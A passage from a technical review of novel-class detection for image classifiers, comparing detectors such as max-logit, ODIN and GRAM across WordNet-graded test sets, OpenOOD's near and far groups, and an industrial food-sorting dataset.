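| By hand, grades 0–1 known | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| By hand, grades 0–2 known | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.684 |

The ranking does not change on the WordNet sets, although ODIN's small lead over softmax disappears at the last threshold. On the hand-labelled sets, the one-class detector falls from first place to last, while the other three keep their order.

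The one-class detector's earlier lead is less impressive because the detector was tuned using novel images from the same benchmark. According to Garcea's description, the tuning procedure tries 12 combinations of settings on each of 17 layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation images, which include those novel images. Softmax and max-logit have nothing to tune. The lead also depends on the performance measure. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, max-logit wrongly accepted slightly fewer novel images than the one-class detector on the ImageNet set without shared names (79.7% against 80.8%) and on all three WordNet sets.

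ODIN's deficit against max-logit probably comes from its pixel shift. Recalcati and colleagues also tested ODIN's other ingredient, the temperature, on its own, and got the same AUROCs as with max-logit. This is what one would expect at a high temperature T. With K classes, the largest softmax probability is then approximately

p(top) ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (z(top) − z̄) / T]

where z̄ is the average logit. The images are then in order of z(top) − z̄, which is nearly the max-logit order if the average logit varies little between images. Adding the pixel shift lowered the AUROC by between 0.01 and 0.04.

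All four detectors do worse as the WordNet threshold rises. Recalcati and colleagues attribute this to the need to separate images by meaning, and a rough calculation shows how the relabelled classes contribute. At a threshold of 0.50, 7,000 of the 25,250 known images come from ImageNet. Suppose the Places365 images keep their max-logit AUROC of 0.698 against the remaining novel classes. The relabelled ImageNet images must then have an AUROC of about 0.57 to produce the overall figure:

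0.723 × 0.698 + 0.277 × 0.57 ≈ 0.663

The same calculation gives about 0.63 at a threshold of 0.40. Max-logit scores are therefore only slightly higher for ImageNet images that count as known under WordNet than for the other ImageNet images, and the difference shrinks as the threshold includes more distant classes. Either the classifier has low confidence even when its label is acceptable, or many of the classes that count as known under WordNet don't fit any scene label well.

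Max-logit's improvement on the hand-labelled sets is harder to explain because these sets both use new ImageNet labels and add scenes from SUN397. SUN397 supplies 63% of the known images in the set with grades 0 and 1, and 294 of its classes are also in Places365. Either change could have raised the AUROC. Testing the hand-labelled ImageNet classes without SUN397 would separate the two effects.

Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of the classifier's mistakes also raise the scores measured with the hand labels. If they label an animal class as known, and the classifier confidently assigns one of its pictures to the wrong scene, the high confidence counts as correct. A tagging system would need to catch such errors. On the Places365 images, softmax best separated the classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.708 for max-logit. The one-class detector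 got 0.472, slightly worse than chance.

### Bank vaults and veterinarians' offices

To find systematic mistakes, Recalcati and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to every label the classifier gave to pictures in that class. Garcea gives the weight of an arrow from class a to label b as the sum of the softmax scores of the a pictures labelled b, divided by the number of a pictures. For example, if the classifier labelled 30 of 50 telescope pictures "bank vault" with an average softmax score of 0.8, the weight would be 0.48. Recalcati and colleagues then removed the weak arrows and the obviously correct ones, which reduced the graph from 41,397 arrows to 1,022.

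Towers, lighthouses and telescopes all had arrows to "bank vault", which Recalcati and colleagues attribute to their round shape. Telescopes and bank vaults have little in common in meaning, so a WordNet scale would place them far apart, although the classifier confuses them.

Most dogs and other pets were assigned to "veterinarian's office" or "kennel", probably because Places365 shows pets much more often in veterinarians' offices than in other scenes. Such a label is fine for a dog on an examination table but wrong for one on a sofa, so no single decision about the class "beagle" can be right for both pictures. Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it impractical to check every image by hand.

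Other strong arrows connected objects with the scenes where people find them. WordNet similarity misses most of these connections because it depends on what kind of thing each word names. A bed is a kind of furniture and a bedroom is a kind of room, so the path between them runs through a very broad category. Galil and colleagues removed pool balls from their benchmark for a similar reason.

### How closely WordNet follows appearance

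In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) measured how well WordNet similarity agrees with visual similarity for pairs of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Their semantic measure averaged five WordNet formulas. Their visual measure averaged two pixel-by-pixel comparisons, an index of structural similarity, a summary of scene layout, and how often five trained networks confused the two classes. The rank correlation between the semantic and visual measures was 0.23.

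The baseline, a measure that only records whether two classes are the same, reached 0.17. The small gap between the two correlations understates how well WordNet tracks visual similarity. Of the 10,000 pairs of classes, 100 pair a class with itself. A yes-or-no measure that is "yes" for 1% of pairs can't have a rank correlation above √(3 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.17, with a ranking that has no ties. The baseline therefore reaches its maximum, which means that identical classes rank at the very top in visual similarity. Leaving out those 100 pairs would lower WordNet's correlation only to about 0.21, so nearly all of it comes from pairs of different classes, which the baseline can't tell apart.

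WordNet agreed better with the networks' confusions alone, with a correlation of 0.39 against a baseline of 0.21. Confusion is also more relevant to detection than pixel similarity. The correlation is about as strong as the one Impiö and Raitoharju found between DNA distance and confusion among freshwater animals (−0.38), though the classes and methods differ. Both correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

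The visual measures may explain part of the weak link with appearance. The five WordNet formulas had an average correlation of 0.89 with one another, compared with 0.17 for the five visual measures. The formulas all use the same hierarchy, as Brust and Denzler point out, so their agreement doesn't prove that the hierarchy is right. But it means the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of visual measure.

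The three strongest disagreements all paired "forest" with an animal that often appears against a similar background. A deer and a forest are far apart in WordNet, but a picture labelled "deer" may consist mostly of trees. The same gap between objects and scenes affects beds and bedrooms. The disagreement is reversed for orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but look quite different.

### Twenty-five times as many dogs

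Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, trace some of these problems to the hierarchy, which organises word meanings rather than objects. It groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Some categories have several parents, so more than one route can connect two classes. The level of detail also varies, and the part of the hierarchy below "dog" is 25 times the size of the part below "cat".

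This unevenness distorts distances measured by counting steps. WordNet puts the Persian and the Siamese directly below "domestic cat", so they are two steps apart. The Yorkshire terrier sits below "terrier", "hunting dog" and "dog", while the Chihuahua sits below "toy dog" and "dog", so they are five steps apart. Counting steps would grade an unfamiliar dog as more distant than an unfamiliar cat only because WordNet divides dogs more finely.

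Lin similarity doesn't solve this. In an invented hierarchy of 20,000 concepts, with 200 under "dog" and 8 under "cat", two breeds whose closest shared category is "dog" have a Lin similarity of 0.47, while two whose closest shared category is "cat" have 0.79. The formula treats "dog" as the broader category because it has more members, whether or not dogs vary more in appearance than cats.

Santurkar and colleagues corrected the hierarchy by hand for the ImageNet-1K classes. They removed categories such as "covering", gave each category a single parent and moved "dog" to the same level as "cat". To check the result, they showed people pictures from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new pictures into those groups. People did better with the corrected groups than with groups that earlier researchers had made from the original hierarchy. The corrected groups are therefore a closer fit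 to what people can see, although the way the earlier researchers formed their groups may explain part of the difference.

### A steady decline and a U shape

The choice of distance measure can change the shape of the accuracy curve. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from known ImageNet classes onto backgrounds from pictures of other classes and tested whether 35 models could still name the object. They measured the distance between the object's class and the background's original class by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points depending on the model. When they measured distance in WordNet steps instead, accuracy fell at first and then recovered.

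The steady decline does not seem to result merely from using classifiers to supply the distances. Models from families that had contributed nothing to the scale also declined, by 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the contributors. Distances from three other networks, each with a new last layer trained to separate the classes, gave a decline of 12.0 points.

The U shape is weaker evidence against WordNet than it seems. Bersch and colleagues also measured the distance between two classes by comparing their pictures using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. This distance ignores word meanings, yet it also produced a U shape, with accuracy ending about two points above where it started. The steady decline may therefore be specific to distances from networks trained to tell these classes apart. The experiment also measures recognition rather than novelty detection.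 Every object belongs to a known class, and the distance describes its background, so a detector's curve for novel classes could look different.

Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, trained artificial learners to use one word for two categories of object. With six of eight trained image networks, the learners did worse when the categories were further apart visually. Once visual distance was known, how closely the categories were related in a taxonomy added no detectable information in the sample tested.

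### The case for using WordNet anyway

WordNet is public, and its hierarchy predates the classifiers being tested. Unlike severity levels, WordNet grades are the same for every detector and don't depend on images, so a detection curve that improves with WordNet distance is a real finding.

A WordNet scale can be useful even when it disagrees with appearance. If a classifier confidently mistook telescopes for bank vaults, a scale based on the classifier's own confidence would grade telescopes as hard, making the mistake look expected. A WordNet scale would show the same mistake as a failure on a distant class, which would help someone who wants to know whether a detector responds to meaning or to shape.

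These advantages apply to the hierarchy more than to any scale built from it. Researchers still choose the formula, the threshold and how to match labels to synsets, and Garcea made some of these choices after seeing results. Fixing them before testing any detector would keep the scale independent. WordNet is also safer for comparing large groups of classes than for grading a single class, since a grade can be badly off for a finely divided category such as "dog" or for an object that usually appears in a known scene. The corrected hierarchy of Santurkar and colleagues would help with the uneven detail, but it covers only ImageNet-1K, so someone would first have to extend it to the thousands of other ImageNet classes that supply most of the novel images.

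## Test sets in four tiers: near, far, extreme and synthetic

Most researchers test detectors on whole image collections grouped as near or far, rather than grading each novel class. For ImageNet classifiers, the usual groups come from OpenOOD. Its near group contains SSB-Hard (the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) and NINCO (the hand-checked set from Bitterwolf and colleagues). Its far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

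*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) based these groups on how well existing detectors did on each set, not on a measure of distance, and called the hard sets near, as Park and colleagues also noted. The paper explains that the 1,000 ImageNet classes are too varied for a clear division by meaning.

"Near" and "far" have also been defined in other ways. In the first version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets had only a semantic shift, while far sets also had an obvious covariate shift. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) calls SSB-Hard near because its classes are close in meaning to the known ones. That is a fair description of a set chosen by WordNet distance, but OpenOOD classed it as near for a different reason.

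### When difficulty defines the groups

Zhang and colleagues observe that detectors often have a much lower AUROC on the near sets than on the far ones, and take this as a sign that the two groups really differ in difficulty. They do differ, but sorting the sets by average AUROC guarantees that. If the average AUROCs of five test sets were random draws from a normal distribution, the two lowest would still average about 1.4 standard deviations below the three highest. The gap is therefore not evidence that closeness to the known classes makes detection hard.

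The grouping can be tested on detectors and networks that came later. If a new detector also performs poorly on SSB-Hard, the set is hard for more than the methods used to sort it, though this doesn't explain why. Being testable in this way is an advantage over severity levels, which change with every detector.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the training classes in many SSB-Hard images but in very few from iNaturalist, which may partly explain why SSB-Hard is harder. Faulty labels can therefore put a set in the near group. But NINCO is also hard and has almost no such images, so labelling faults don't fully explain why some sets are hard.

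Tuning may also widen the gap. OpenOOD chooses detectors' settings for ImageNet using 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, one of the far sets, so those settings could suit far images better than near ones. This can't affect softmax or max-logit, which have no settings to tune.

Park and colleagues found the same order using the curvature of the loss rather than a confidence score. Curvature is how sharply a network's loss bends when its weights change slightly. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, their measure of total curvature was about 26,800 for known images, 46,500 for near ones and 61,300 for far ones. The near and far sets therefore differ in something besides the results used to sort them. But curvature still depends on the same network's response to the images, so it doesn't show that the near sets are closer in meaning.

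### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, added two tiers to OpenOOD's groups. The extreme tier contains MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). The synthetic tier contains computer-made images that imitate problems such as a failing camera sensor.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detection methods on 56 networks. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K and differ only in their training, so differences in architecture and size can't affect the results, as they could with the 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested. They then split the variation in AUROC into the parts due to the tier, the network, the method and their combinations. The combination of network and method, for example, covers results that depend on which network is paired with which method.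 Krumpl and colleagues also repeated the analysis, leaving out each tier in turn.

| Source of variation | All four tiers | Without the near tier |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | 34.2% | 6.8% |
| Network and method | 21.1% | 33.9% |
| Network | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Method | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Method and tier | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Network and tier | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| All three | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% | 10.6% |

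Tier explains more of the variation than any other factor, but only when the near tier is included. Without it, average differences between the far, extreme and synthetic tiers account for less than 7% of the variation. This suggests that the four tiers represent roughly two grades of difficulty, one for near and one for the other three.

The ceiling on AUROC could hide some differences among the easier tiers, but not all of them. Results often varied most between networks on the extreme and synthetic images, which would be impossible if every detector scored close to perfect. A method that works well on digits with one network may work badly with another.

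The table also shows that the methods' ranking depends on the tier. Overall differences between methods explain 7.1% of the variation, and differences specific to particular tiers explain another 5.3%. Krumpl and colleagues identify methods that alter activations near the end of the network, such as ReAct and ASH, as unreliable on extreme and synthetic images. They suspect that the last layers have already discarded the details needed to recognize a very simple image as novel. GRAM, which compares activation patterns in many layers with those seen in training, was more stable on these images.

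SCALE, another method that adjusts activations, had the best average rank of the 21 methods across all tiers, at 5.15. GRAM averaged 6.54, and the 95% intervals for the two overlap.

### Detection rises with accuracy, then falls

The original ResNet-50 recipe gives an accuracy of 76.19%. Among less accurate networks, higher accuracy went with better detection. Among more accurate ones, detection tended to get worse. Krumpl and colleagues found this pattern in all four tiers. Here are some of the networks, with AUROCs averaged over all methods and test sets:

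| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest version | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| Same procedure with unaltered images | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| timm A3 | 77.5% | 0.791 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 |

The rise comes mostly from fifteen adversarially trained networks, whose training images were altered to varying degrees. Both accuracy and detection fall as the alterations get stronger. The rise therefore gives little evidence about whether other ways to make a weak classifier more accurate would also improve detection.

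Krumpl and colleagues call the fall weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and AUROC, but this probably understates it. They also report an overall correlation of 0.04 as highly significant, which would be impossible with only 56 data points, so they apparently used the separate results for each method and test set. Large differences between methods and test sets would then have hidden the differences between networks. Using the published average for each of the 26 networks above 76.19% accuracy gives a rank correlation of about −0.54.

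Accuracy is unlikely to cause the fall. The networks trained with timm A3, MixUp and AugMix are almost equally accurate, yet their average AUROCs range from 0.791 to 0.897. They differ in how they were trained. MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another. TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques, including label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1.

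Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods made the network's features more compressed and increased the overlap between the largest logits of known and novel images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, max-logit wrongly accepted 30.6% of iNaturalist images on the original network, 57.7% after MixUp, 70.9% after CutMix and 77.5% after TorchVision 2. ReAct's error rate rose from 16.8% to 88.6%, because it relies on novel images producing a certain pattern of high activations, and that pattern faded. A published ranking of detectors on the original ResNet-50 can therefore be badly wrong for a newer version of the same network.

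AugMix may do better because it mixes distorted copies of a single picture, so it never blends two classes. The study doesn't isolate this effect, and timm A2 shows that a very accurate network can still detect new classes fairly well.

Higher accuracy should help the softmax score a little, because the score separates novel images better from known images that the network classifies correctly. Averaged over the networks and tiers, its AUROC was 0.907 for correctly classified known images and 0.677 for misclassified ones. If a network classified five more of every hundred known images correctly, the AUROC would therefore rise by 0.05 × (0.907 − 0.677), or about 0.01. A change of training recipe can easily have a larger effect. For GRAM, both figures were 0.897, so higher accuracy doesn't help it in this way.

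Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues both found that more accurate classifiers were usually better detectors. Their results are compatible with the ones here. Both groups compared many architectures using one or a few scores, and a larger or better architecture may improve accuracy and detection together in a way that a new training recipe for the same ResNet-50 does not.

### Do the tiers form one scale?

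The extreme tier breaks the progression in distance of meaning that the order near, far, extreme suggests. Fashion-MNIST includes T-shirts and sandals, which are also ImageNet-1K classes. A tiny grey sandal is a known class in an unfamiliar style, so a detector that flags it as a new class is wrong, but the test counts the detection as a success. MNIST digits differ from ImageNet photographs in both meaning and style. The stripes and random noise in the synthetic tier have no meaning, so their distance in meaning can't be measured.

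Style therefore changes at least as much as content from the near tier to the extreme tier. A detector that responds only to style could perform steadily better along the tiers without being any better at detecting new classes. Yang and colleagues found that some newer scores tend to respond more to style than to content.

Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy called full-spectrum detection. They add images of known classes with a covariate shift, such as blurred photographs, to the known side of the test. A detector then loses points for flagging a blurry photograph of a dog as novel. They report that this test is much harder than the standard one for all current approaches.

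Another remedy is to choose the near classes by meaning before running any detector. ImageNet-X, a 2025 test for vision-language models, does this by using classes under the same WordNet parent.

### Almonds, wheat and cigarette butts

Style is easier to control when photographing in a factory than when collecting photographs from the web. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed small objects as they fell through a prototype sorting machine, always with the same camera and a plain blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of them food. People checked 63,936 images and found only 25 that showed something unexpected.

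The set has four tasks, whose known classes are, respectively, seven kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. Near classes are the remaining food classes, and far classes are non-food objects such as stones and glass. Only the near and far tiers come from the machine. The extreme tier consists of pictures from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and the synthetic tier is computer-generated.

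Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 methods on a small ResNet and a small transformer. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over both networks and all four tasks:

| Method | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| ODIN | 0.838 | 0.911 | 0.867 | 0.845 |
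| Mahalanobis | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.897 |
| Softmax | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| Max-logit | 0.783 | 0.851 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ATS | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.956 |

All 22 methods did better on far classes than on near ones. This is stronger evidence than the gap in OpenOOD, because the tiers were based on the kind of object rather than on detectors' results. Image style may still explain a small part of the difference, since the researchers set up the lighting and camera for food and acknowledge that glass and other non-food objects can come out overexposed or full of reflections.

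Beyond the far tier, greater distance no longer makes detection easier for most methods. Fifteen of the 22 methods did worse on extreme images than on far ones, and ten did worse on extreme images than on near ones. Max-logit, for example, is better at telling almonds from other food than from landscapes and textures. ATS, which adjusts the softmax temperature for each image using activations from many layers, ranks 18th on near classes, 11th on far and second on extreme. Someone who tested only the extreme tier would choose ATS over ViM, although ViM is much better on near and far classes, the kinds of object that actually fall through the machine.

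A likely cause of the poor extreme results is that training only on small objects against a blue background never pushes a network to give low logits to a landscape. Results with ConvNeXt-P, a small convolutional network, are consistent with this. On the almond task, pretraining on ImageNet raised its softmax AUROC from 0.731 to 0.877 for near classes and from 0.575 to 0.939 for extreme ones, so the extreme tier went from being harder than the near tier to being easier. Some of the larger gain may come from exposure to ImageNet itself, which is also one of the four extreme sets.

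The methods also rank differently than they do on ImageNet. Scores that use features or earlier layers do best here, while ASH, SCALE and ReAct do best on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests. Krumpl and colleagues note that the classes form tighter and better separated clusters in the sorting data, which should help any score that measures distance to known images. The overall difficulty is similar to that of the ImageNet tests, for which they cite AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.81 on near sets and from 0.54 to 0.97 on far ones, depending on the method.

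Even where the order of the tiers holds, each tier covers a wide range. In the almond task, "near" includes 380 food classes, from peanuts to pasta. In the task with 324 known foods, it includes mostly damaged items, shells and spoiled products. A far class can also be harder to detect than a near one. On the almond task, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets, a far class, but 79.4% of blanched peanuts, a near one. It accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts.

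A food company would probably want a more lenient threshold, because rejecting 5% of good almonds is expensive. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report results with 99% of known images accepted. GRAM let through an average of 54.6% of near images and 36.9% of far ones across the tasks at that threshold, but none of the extreme ones.
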